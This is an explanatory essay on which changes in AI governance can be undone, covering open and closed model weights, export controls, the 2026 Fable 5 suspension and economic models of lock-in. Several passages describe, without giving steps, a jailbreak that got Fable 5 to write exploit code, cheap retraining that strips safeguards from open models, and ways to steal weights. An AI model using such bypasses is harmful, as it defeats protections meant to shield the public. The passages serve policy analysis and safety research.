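# Which changes in how AI is governed can be undone, and which cannot

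## What does it mean to undo a change in how AI is governed?

The governance of artificial intelligence (AI) covers the laws, company policies, ownership arrangements and international agreements that determine who may build AI systems, who may use them and who oversees them. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, also counts voluntary standards, industry norms and the habits of individual design teams. A regime is the set of rules, owners and overseers under which people develop and use AI at a given time, and a transition is a move from one regime to another. Most of the argument over AI policy concerns which transition to make. Less of it concerns what happens if a transition turns out to be a mistake, which depends on whether anyone can undo it and what they would have to give up to do so.

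Four transitions come up again and again.

AI can move from open to restricted access. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, lets anyone download, run and modify it. Under restricted access, people can use the model only through the developer's servers or with its approval, so the developer can cut them off. Meta has moved in both directions. Starting in 2023, it published the weights of its Llama models, but it later kept its newer Muse Spark models closed. In August 2026 it released a small open model, Muse Glimmer (SiliconANGLE, *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters*, 2026). On October 15 it published the weights of the far larger Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, according to Chen's *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (2026).

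AI can also move from a multipolar situation, in which several developers or states compete without binding common limits, to a coordinated one. Governments tried weak coordination through a series of summits that began in Britain in 2023 and produced voluntary promises on safety. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing declaration. Schiff takes this refusal as a sign that voluntary coordination is brittle.

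Control of AI can pass from companies to governments. Companies do most of the advanced research and hold the inside information about it. The United States took a modest step toward public control in October 2023, when President Biden's executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Nationalising a laboratory would be a much bigger step in that direction.

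Oversight can also pass from national to international bodies. The European Union's AI Act is the clearest working case, since it binds every member state and gives authority to a central AI Office. It also applies to foreign firms. When Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September 2026 and would not say whether it would publish the weights, Constantin (2026) noted in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the Act's exemption for open-source models does not cover frontier models, the most capable ones. A Californian company that releases such a model openly in Europe must still meet the Act's requirements.

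Each of these moves can also be made in the opposite direction, and one direction can be much harder than the other. Publishing a finished model takes an upload, while recalling it means finding every copy. With the summits, undoing was the easier direction. Diplomats spent more than a year building up shared promises, and two governments could damage them in a day by not signing. There is no general rule that loosening is easy and tightening hard, or the reverse. The switching cost, meaning everything people spend or lose in moving from one regime to another, has to be worked out for each transition and each direction.

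### Repealing a rule and restoring a situation

"Undoing" a change can mean two things, and people who argue about it often mean different ones. Rule reversal means repealing or ending the rule, order or treaty that made the change. Restoration means a return to the earlier conditions, including who has the technology, who can make it and who sells it.

Revoking a policy does not necessarily undo its effects, even when the policy was short-lived. The American executive order on AI was revoked with one signature less than fifteen months after it was issued. But the Commerce Department had already set up an AI Safety Institute to help carry it out, and the institute outlived the order under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

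Restoration may require some or all of the following.

1. The legal rule has to go. This is usually the easy part, though not equally easy everywhere. A president can revoke an executive order alone. To repeal the AI Act, the European Commission would have to propose it, and the Parliament and the member governments would have to agree.
2. The physical stock has to go back to what it was. Copies of weights, chips in foreign data centres and warheads in a bunker all stay where they are when a legislature changes its mind.
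3. So does the knowledge. People who learned a technique under the new regime keep it. The problem also runs the other way, because much skill is tacit: people pick it up by doing and from colleagues, documents do not fully capture it, and it fades when a team stops working.
4. Firms and interests grow up under a regime and lose if it ends. Schiff describes an industry of private audit firms and AI ethics startups that is forming around AI rules, with encouragement from regulators. Each has a reason to oppose repeal.
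5. Rivals adapt. They build products, win customers and train staff on the assumption that the regime will last, and they do not stop because somebody else has reversed course.

Meta's return to open weights is a good test of that last item. Two days after the release, Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, called Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model by quite some margin. He judged that it and a release from the startup Reflection had together roughly halved the gap between the best American and the best Chinese open models. Without those two models, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would have been better than any Western one. Meta reversed its policy completely, at least for this model, but about half the gap remained even with Reflection's release.

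Meta's closure may not explain all of the lost ground. The Chinese company DeepSeek had already overtaken Llama in early 2025, when Meta was still publishing its models, so Meta might have fallen behind anyway. Judging any restoration involves the same difficulty, because conditions would have changed under the old regime too. A fair test compares today with where things would otherwise have been, which nobody can observe directly.

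### Why a regime stays after its reasons have gone

Hysteresis is the persistence of an effect after its cause is gone. Isaac (1992), in *Hysteresis*, traces the word to James Alfred Ewing, a nineteenth-century physicist who studied how iron stays partly magnetized after a magnetic field is removed. Economists borrowed the word to describe how past events continue to affect the present.

*Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) describes what happens when a town stops putting sewage into a lake. The nutrients in the water eventually fall, but at any given nutrient level the lake holds more algae than it did when nutrients were rising, because the algae have taken up nutrients and recycle them as they sink. Another species can also take the trout's place in the food chain, and then the trout stay away even when the water's chemistry is nearly back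 to what it was. If the town stops earlier, the trout do return, though perhaps only after many years and perhaps not in full.

Firms behave in a similar way. *Investment and Hysteresis* (Dixit, 1992) starts from the observation that companies wait to invest until the price of their product is well above its long-run cost. Once in a market, they stay for long periods while losing money.

A little arithmetic shows why this can be perfectly sensible. Take two regimes, A and B. Let g be B's yearly advantage over A, all things counted; when A is the better regime, g is negative. Suppose people expect g to last, and let r be the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which they value later gains less than present ones. A gain of g every year is then worth g / r today. Moving from A to B pays when that exceeds the cost of entry:

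g > r × cost of entry

For a country already in B, going back to A pays when the yearly loss from staying, valued the same way, exceeds the cost of exit:

g < −r × cost of exit

If r = 5%, the entry cost is 100 and the exit cost is 300, the thresholds are +5 and −15. Between those thresholds, the existing regime stays in place, whichever it is.

A government starts in A and moves to B when g rises to 6. Some years later the facts change and g drops to −10. B is now worse than A by 10 a year, a loss worth 200 today, so a government with neither regime in place would choose A. This government is still right to stay in B, because going back costs 300. Its neighbour, which never left A, faces the same g of −10 and is right to stay in A. The two countries face the same present facts but have different regimes because their histories differ.

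The thresholds depend heavily on how long people expect the advantage to last, and in AI it would be odd to expect anything to last forever. If g will hold for ten years and then vanish, the same costs give thresholds of about +13 and −39, so the band in which nobody switches widens from 20 to 52. A higher discount rate also widens the band. At 10%, the original thresholds double. A politician who cares mostly about the next election behaves like someone with a very high discount rate. Fast-changing technology and short political horizons therefore both make regimes harder to change, even if the switching costs stay the same.

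A one-way move is the extreme case, in which restoring the earlier arrangement is impossible or would take more than any likely government or company would commit. The lower threshold is then so low that no plausible value of g reaches it. There are many degrees of difficulty between this and a change that takes no effort to undo, as arms-control specialists have found with disarmament.

### The value of waiting

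Someone who knows that a move is hard to undo has a reason to wait before making it. Arrow and Fisher (1974) modeled this idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the French economist Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year. In Arrow and Fisher's setting, a developer who leaves a valley wild this year can still clear it next year, but clearing it cannot be undone. Fisher and Hanemann describe the finding this way: a decision-maker who ignores the chance of learning more will always understate the case for keeping the land as it is, even if they are not averse to risk.

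Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government must decide whether to open up a technology. Opening it has a 0.7 probability of turning out well, which yields +20, and a 0.3 probability of turning out badly, which yields −40. Leaving it closed yields 0. If the government waits a year, it will learn which case holds, but the good case will yield 3 less because the benefits arrive late. If it could instead open the technology now and close it again on bad news, the bad case would yield −9 rather than −40.

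| Choice | Good case (0.7) | Bad case (0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never open | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open irreversibly now | +20 | −40 | +2 |
| Wait a year, then open only in the good case | +17 | 0 | +11.9 |
| Open reversibly now | +20 | −9 | +11.3 |

A conventional analysis compares +2 with 0 and favours opening at once. Opening passes that test but is still a poor decision, because waiting is worth 9.9 more. Economists call this difference the quasi-option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its manual on cost-benefit analysis, defines it as the expected value of waiting minus the best value available from committing immediately.

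Waiting comes out only slightly better than opening reversibly here, and small changes in the numbers would reverse the order. Opening now would be better if the loss in the bad case under reversible opening were below 7, or if the loss from delay in the good case were above about 3.9. Being able to close again can substitute for knowing the effects in advance, which matters when they can be learned only from use. A year of laboratory tests, for example, may reveal little about what millions of people will do with a model.

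Waiting is the better choice here only because the government learns something from the year of study. If the study teaches it nothing, the government faces the same gamble with a smaller prize, worth −0.1 instead of +2. If the study catches only half of the bad cases, waiting is worth 5.9, which is still better than opening at once but about half as good as before. An official who wants to delay should be able to say what the government will learn by waiting.

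The result is clearest for all-or-nothing choices. Later theorists have found that the case for holding back is not always valid when a decision-maker can open a technology partly, or to some users. Doing nothing can also be the irreversible choice, as in Fisher and Hanemann's model of a polluted lake. If the town cleans up now and the lake turns out to be hardy, it can start polluting again, but if it does not clean up and the trout vanish, later action comes too late. The OECD finds that climate policy involves both kinds of irreversibility, since money spent on cutting emissions cannot be recovered and warming that has already happened cannot be reversed.

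There is little evidence on how large the value of waiting is in practice, and it is mixed. The OECD cites a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests, by Bulte and colleagues, which found that the value of waiting existed but mattered much less than getting the ordinary valuations right. It also cites a survey of 158 people about water quality in Clear Lake, Iowa, in which the price they put on giving up the chance to learn was more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. Neither case is close to AI, where a figure like 0.7 would itself be a guess, so the arithmetic is better for seeing which facts matter than for settling a decision.

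### Costs that grow with time

The sums so far treat the exit cost as fixed, but there are good reasons to think it grows. Political scientists study this as path dependence. The standard treatment, Pierson's *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), uses the term narrowly, for processes in which each step down a path makes the next step in the same direction more likely, because the cost of switching to a once-plausible alternative keeps rising.

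His illustration is an urn with one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. Nobody can predict the final mix, which could be nearly all red or nearly all black. But in each run the proportion of colours settles down, because early draws have a large effect on it and late draws have almost none.

Pierson explains why a real institution might behave like the urn with four conditions from the economist Brian Arthur's work on technology. Set-up costs are high, people get better at using what they have, the thing becomes more useful as others adopt it, and people back the option they expect to win, which helps it win. An AI licensing office would meet all four. It costs a lot to create and less to keep, company lawyers learn its forms, foreign regulators copy its categories, and investors back the firms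 that already hold licences. In the formula, if these effects add 50 a year to an exit cost that starts at 300, the threshold for going back falls from −15 to −40 within ten years. The figure of 50 is also invented, and the example is meant to show only the direction of the change.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that lock-in of this sort should be rare. If another option would be better in the long run, somebody can make money by backing it through early losses, and patents and capital markets reward that patience. Pierson accepts that this argument has force for products. But nobody can patent an institution or raise venture capital for one. Politics also lacks the competition that drives out bad firms, politicians have short horizons, and most constitutions make changing a rule harder than keeping it.

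Both sides have a point, but about different parts of AI governance. Whether a company opens or closes its next model is largely a market choice, and Meta reversed its choice quickly. Statutes and agencies look more like the institutions Pierson describes, though even there lock-in is only a tendency. Pierson cites the sociologist Theda Skocpol's count of 58 American voluntary associations that had at some time enrolled more than 1% of the population (half that for groups open to one sex). Twenty-six were still above that threshold, some after more than a century, but the other 32 had dropped below it. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, complains that people now apply the term to almost any process in which someone can find, or claim, increasing returns. Calling an AI regime path dependent does not establish how hard it would be to leave, which still has to be estimated.

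Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, applies Pierson's argument to AI and lists, among the main risks, governance that responds too slowly to shape a trajectory before it locks in. He presents this as a concept for others to test and has no data for it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, had already described this worry as a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people could steer it easily, but they know too little about its effects to know which way. By the time the effects are clear, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and steering it has become slow and expensive.

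Europe has faced both halves of Collingridge's dilemma. Officials there had worked on AI rules for some years when generative AI, the kind that writes text and makes images, became popular in late 2022 and, in Schiff's account, largely caught them by surprise. They quickly reworked the AI Act while it was still a draft, but Schiff expects major updates to be harder now that it is law. Scholars of regulation often describe this as a pacing problem, in which technology changes faster than lawmakers can respond. Collingridge's dilemma is harder to solve, because a faster legislature would only have to act sooner, before anyone knows what to do.

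Waiting to learn more can be the most cautious option or the least cautious one, depending on whether the choices stay open in the meantime. In the invented example, the technology stayed closed during the year of study, so every choice was still available at the end. Suppose instead that it is already open and copies are spreading, and that after a year nobody can recall them. Restricting it today yields 0. Waiting yields +20 with probability 0.7 and −40 with probability 0.3, which is the same irreversible gamble as before, with an expected value of +2. The year of study adds nothing to that value because any bad news comes too late to act on. Collingridge preferred decisions that stay easy to correct, which in this example would mean finding a way to keep the loss closer to 9 than to 40 while the evidence comes in.

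## Can access to an AI model be closed again after it has been opened?

Whether access can be closed again depends mostly on who holds the weights. When a model runs only on its developer's servers, users send it requests and get back text, but they never have a copy of the model. The developer can end access for one customer, one country or everybody by changing the software that checks accounts.

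A developer publishes a model's weights by uploading the files to a site such as Hugging Face, the main library of open models. People download them, compress them to fit smaller machines, retrain them on their own data and upload the results under new names. Other people build those versions into products. If the developer later deletes the original files, people can no longer download them from that page, but existing copies still work, and nobody has a list of them.

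### The suspension of Fable 5

The American government tested the first mechanism in June 2026. On June 9 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work under a programme called Project Glasswing.

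At 5:21 pm Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive to suspend access to its model Fable 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone worldwide. That evening, the programmer Simon Willison had a script sending Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, logged a reply shortly before 9:58 pm and an error message at 9:59, less than five hours after the directive arrived.

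The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic did not think this justified a recall. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reported that every other model it tested could reproduce the exploit, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in that finding, but the models tested also included Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its Kimi models. Washington could have ordered the American models offline too, but it had no way to do the same to Kimi.

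Access came back in stages. On June 26 the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). On June 30 the Commerce Department lifted the export controls on both models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Fable 5 returned for users around the world on July 1, about eighteen days after it went offline. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for its wider group of partners in the United States and abroad.

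Bove judged that this put the AI market back where it was before the government stepped in. That is close to right for someone choosing a model, but the restored service was slightly different. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small automated system that screens requests, to block the technique in the Amazon report. It does so more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

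Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to models that push the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before release. It promised staff to work beside the testers, a significant allocation of computing power for government research, and early access to its threat reports. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began drafting a common scale for rating how serious a safeguard bypass is. The suspension did not cause all of this, since Anthropic had already worked with government testers for nearly two years and an executive order of June 2 had set out a new approach. The promises are voluntary, so on paper the company could withdraw them, but the possibility of another government directive gives it a reason to keep them.

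The precedent is the hardest part to undo. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls and advises companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. Anthropic had said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a transparent process set out in statute. When the controls ended, it was still asking for binding rules that would apply equally to every frontier developer. Bove noted that the company faced the risk of another shutdown as it planned to sell shares to the public. Although the Commerce Department lifted the controls, developers and investors still know that the government can use this power overnight, and they will plan accordingly.

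The suspension did less damage than it might have because Fable 5 was three days old, so few businesses can have built much on it, and because the error message in Willison's log directed users to an older model, Opus 4.8. Switching off a model that thousands of companies had relied on for a year would do far more damage. Closing access through a server is technically easy at any time, but it becomes politically and commercially harder as use grows.

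### Copies that nobody can recall

If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5 on June 9, the directive could have stopped only the company's own service. Meta had learned this from a leak three years earlier. In February 2023 it announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights only to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown notices to websites hosting copies, but people were also sharing the files directly with one another. By the middle of March, hobbyists had a version running on a laptop, and a group at Stanford had spent less than $600 retraining the smallest LLaMA model to follow instructions. In July Meta published the successor, Llama 2, under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

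Meta had restricted who could receive LLaMA, which is a much weaker control than keeping a model on a server. The restriction fails if even one of the hundreds or thousands of approved recipients passes the files on.

The open-weight models that now worry U.S. officials are mostly Chinese. OpenRouter passes developers' requests to many competing models. Eight of its ten most used models in August 2026 were open-weight, and Chinese companies had built seven of them, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) attributed this rapid uptake to permissive licences, aggressive pricing and close collaboration among developers. It warned that American companies could keep a narrow lead in capability and still lose the power to set technical standards.

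In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, summarised their warning that if the models take root, removing them will take several years and cost taxpayers billions. The chairmen based that estimate on telecommunications equipment. In their foreword for the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), they recalled that a congressional committee warned about the Chinese suppliers Huawei and ZTE in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. For AI models, they wrote that replacement "can take months of work".

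The evidence from companies fits the shorter estimate, at least for a firm that knows which models it runs. *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) reports that the food delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. DoorDash estimated that replacing one of them, embedded in a larger system, could take six months. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

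Finding the models could take longer than replacing them. A telephone company can easily locate a Huawei radio on a mast, but a model may have been renamed and built into a supplier's product. The House Committee on Homeland Security chairmen consider such derived models far harder to trace than equipment. Sales figures are little help, because Airbnb and DoorDash both told investigators that they had paid Chinese developers nothing. Years is therefore a reasonable guess for how long finding and replacing the models would take across the whole economy, and probably too long an estimate for a single well-run company, though nobody has measured either.

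Removal would also be easier with a good replacement. The chairmen concluded that the United States lacked an open-weight model competitive on price and performance. Lambert has found that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese ones of the same size and ability, so many companies might switch willingly if Western models were as good. In July 2026 some of the largest American technology companies were resisting broad restrictions on Chinese models, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026). By September Washington had debated a ban and decided against it, according to Mozilla.

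### How long a closed model stays ahead

Keeping a model closed delays the day when anyone can download something as good. Raschka (2026) measured this delay in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by finding the first publicly available closed model to match each open model's score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that companies may have reached these levels earlier with private models.

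His figures also show that Kimi K3.1 Pro scores higher than the original Fable 5, since the first closed model to match Kimi's score was a later version, Fable 5.1. In June the American government briefly barred all foreigners from using Fable 5. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, 148 days after Fable 5 came out, and anyone in the world could then download a higher-scoring model.

That comparison uses a general index, and the gap is wider in some fields. The research group Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. For cyber capabilities, Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* placed the Chinese model GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the preceding version, GLM-5.2, and estimated a gap of four to seven months,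 down from six to ten in its earlier evaluations.

*How far behind are open models*, by the team that runs the WeirdML benchmark, compares public with private tests and estimates that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. On that estimate, a four-month lag would be nearer eight. Even so, restricting access gains only months before open models catch up. In spring 2026, Anthropic judged Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, too dangerous for general release. Five months later, according to the House chairmen, an American developer reported that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete software exploits at a comparable level.

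### How closed models leak

A developer can copy some of a closed model's abilities without seeing its weights. In distillation, the developer sends the model a large number of questions and trains another model to produce similar answers. A Stanford group did this in 2023 when it retrained LLaMA on about 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had generated.

American companies and officials now accuse Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models on a large scale. In February 2026 OpenAI sent Congress a memo alleging that DeepSeek had taken its intellectual property to train models and had kept doing so over the previous year (FDD, *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property*, 2026). In April the House Select Committee on China accused China of extracting American capabilities through "industrial-scale fraud" (Pearson, *China Gets Restricted AI Chips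 Via Smuggling, House Panel Says*, 2026). That month the Select Committee and the House Committee on Homeland Security opened a joint investigation, citing the same concern, and concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities taken from American models (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*, 2026).

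It is hard to establish from outside how much open models depend on distillation. OpenAI competes with DeepSeek and the chairmen were arguing for new restrictions, so both may have had reason to overstate it. A developer also still needs computing power and skilled researchers to turn millions of answers into a good model. But distillation could keep open models close behind however carefully American companies guard their weights. The chairmen described networks of proxies and fraudulent accounts used to collect the answers. Such accounts get in because Anthropic can't tell where its users come from, which is also why it cut off everybody in June. Switching a model off stops the collection, but the collector keeps every answer already gathered.

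A model's full weights can also be leaked or stolen. In January 2024, an employee of an early customer of the French company Mistral leaked a compressed copy of a Mistral model, and the company's chief executive publicly confirmed the leak. Spies could take weights more quietly. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at the think tank RAND, lists 38 ways to attack a developer's weights, from bribing staff to breaking into the hardware. A thief who keeps a stolen model private ends the developer's control over it without giving the public access, and the developer may not find out.

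### Whether publishing weights is irreversible

A developer that publishes a model loses control of its safeguards, which matters as much as the copies people usually mention first when they call publication irreversible. Anthropic repaired Fable 5 for all its users at once by adding a classifier on its own servers. Someone who runs a model at home can leave out such filters or retrain the model until it stops refusing. The House chairmen estimated that the computing needed to strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model would cost a few thousand dollars. A developer that discovers a dangerous weakness after publication can release a corrected version, but people who prefer the flawed one will keep it.

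Researchers have tried to make open models resist this kind of retraining. One approach simulates the attack during training, so that the model learns to keep its refusals when someone tries to remove them. Results published in 2024 looked promising, but *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2025) showed that modest changes to the attack could defeat such defences, and that a method can look durable because its developers tested it too narrowly.

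Another approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues, in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), removed text related to biological weapons before training a small model. Retraining the model on such text did not restore the missing knowledge, even when the retraining was much heavier than what had defeated earlier defences. However, the model could still use dangerous information if a user put it in the prompt. The method also suits biology better than hacking, since finding a software flaw takes largely the same knowledge as fixing one.

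By late 2026 the leading companies had not solved this problem. When Meta published Muse Spark Open in October, it gave the model extra safety training and reported strong safeguards in the risk categories it had measured. The documentation that Lambert quotes still recommends that users add guardrails. That is sensible advice for a business, but it does not stop a criminal. The research so far suggests that developers can make retraining more expensive, which could help a good deal if it prices out amateurs, but much less against a state.

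The best argument on the other side is that models go out of date. In Epoch AI's table of scores, the May 2025 update of DeepSeek's R1 has 142 points, and Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, has about 152. Both are open, and few companies starting a project today would choose the older one. Copies of LLaMA from the 2023 leak still exist, but hardly anyone worries about them, so on this view the leak no longer matters.

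That is a good argument about markets, but it is flawed as an argument about danger, because an old open model becomes harmless mainly when a better open model replaces it. An attacker ignores R1 because Kimi is available. If every developer stopped publishing weights tomorrow, Kimi K3.1 Pro would remain the best model anyone could download for as long as the halt lasted. Closed models would keep improving, and defenders could use them, so some attacks would get harder, but the old model would keep its abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that in October 2026 GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the updates. It did this for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 will still be able to do this in 2030, so the danger then will depend on whether updates reach users faster.

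Hardware limits who can use the copies. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), running that model at home takes two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers, each with up to 512 gigabytes of memory. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 27% named the cost of computing as a challenge with open models. But smaller models keep improving. Meta's Muse Glimmer runs on a single consumer graphics card (Davison, *Meta launches open AI model*, 2026). In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for such cards were a year or less behind the most capable models. Hardware therefore delays a given ability from reaching ordinary computers by about a year.

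Governments could also use hardware to restrict access, because most people who use a very large open model do so through companies that run it for them. Meta listed seven such services when it released Muse Spark Open, and a government could order any of them in its jurisdiction to stop offering a model. It could also forbid companies such as Airbnb to run one on their own machines. These orders would close a model to most of the public, but not to people willing to break the law, who are the ones safety officials fear most.

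A developer can still close access to future models, because it decides again with each release. On April 8, 2026, Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model, which *Meta's Muse Spark is here* (The Next Web, 2026) describes as a break with the company's Llama tradition. No law required the change, and it took effect immediately, but the Llama weights already released stayed in circulation. Mark Zuckerberg said the same day that the Muse family would include new open models, according to *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (Ars Technica, 2026), and the first two followed within about six months.

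Meta only partly returned to its old policy. Days before it published Muse Spark Open, it introduced its most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, and kept them closed. Lambert thinks the open model is probably Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, which would make it older than the closed version 1.3. Under the new licence, a company that earns more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate agreement with Meta to deploy the model in its products. The terms also cover the model's outputs. Lambert expects many users to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only the worst violations.

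By offering a model on its servers for months before publishing the weights, a company can see what millions of people do with the model while it can still switch it off. This is a form of waiting to learn, and it corresponds to opening reversibly in the previous section's invented example. The company doesn't learn everything, though, because people on Meta's servers use the model with its filters on, and nobody sees what they would do with the filters removed.

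Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, so an outside check is most useful just before publication. American policy has so far done the opposite. The White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risk of certain closed models, which the government could still switch off after release. The scheme reportedly does not cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

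One company's decision to close its next model also does little to reduce open access if others keep publishing theirs. When Meta made Muse Spark a closed model in April, developers could still download strong Chinese models, and they did. To end the release of new open models everywhere, at least the American and Chinese developers would have to agree to stop, or separately decide to stop at about the same time. Separate decisions are possible, since some new licences for Chinese models already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and the House chairmen cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If Beijing did restrict access, Airbnb could keep running the version of Qwen it already has but would have to look elsewhere for its next model.

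## If export controls are lifted, does the earlier market return?

A government cannot recall a published model, but it can still control the chips that train and run such models. Chips are physical objects, and most of the best ones come from one American company, Nvidia, which has them made in Taiwan. The United States began restricting their sale to China in 2022. It has since tightened, loosened and retightened the rules several times, so there is now some direct evidence of what happens to a market when a government lifts a control.

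### How one agency can change the rules overnight

An export control requires a seller to get a government licence before sending certain goods or know-how abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the controls on products with both civilian and military uses. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item, its destination and its user. BIS keeps a control list that describes chips by their performance. It also sorts countries into groups, and China is in the group under an American arms embargo. Almost any sale to the end users named on another BIS list, the Entity List, needs a licence. Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones, network equipment and AI chips, has been on that list since 2019.

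Goods that need an export licence are not necessarily banned. Officials refuse nearly every application under a "presumption of denial", but may approve one under case-by-case review. They can therefore open or close a market without changing the control list. The rules also cover many goods that foreign factories make with American technology, including the chips that TSMC makes for Nvidia in Taiwan.

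Most American agencies have to publish a draft rule, collect comments and wait before the rule takes effect. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from these requirements. BIS can act even faster by writing to a single company, and the directive that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 also involved no public rulemaking. BIS can loosen controls just as quickly. In September 2025 it extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its lists. About six weeks later, after a trade truce with China, BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) put that extension on hold.

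### Chips and China, 2022 to 2026

The controls BIS released on October 7, 2022 covered advanced chips and the machines that make them. They cut Chinese buyers off from products such as Nvidia's A100, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Nvidia then designed slower versions that stayed under the limits. A year later BIS lowered the limits in an update, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit them.

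In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and created the first export controls on model weights, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Trump administration charts new path on AI export controls*. On May 13, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

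Formally rescinding the Diffusion Rule took another eighteen months. BIS stopped enforcing the rule but left its text in the regulations. The rule had also moved a 2023 requirement, which covered chips sold to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, into a different section, and exporters wrote to BIS to ask whether that requirement still applied (Holland & Knight, 2026). BIS answered on May 31, 2026 that it did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule only on November 19, 2026. Reversing a rule is usually the easy part, but it can still leave people unsure for a year about what the law is.

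Nvidia's H20 chip was a cleaner test of whether the market returns. In April 2025 the Trump administration required Nvidia to get licences to sell the chip in China, which stopped sales, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, largely for stock it could no longer sell. The administration reversed itself in July, after lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, and announced in August that it would take 15% of the revenue. The ban had lasted three months, but sales did not recover. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, and officials discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter in which the ban began to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

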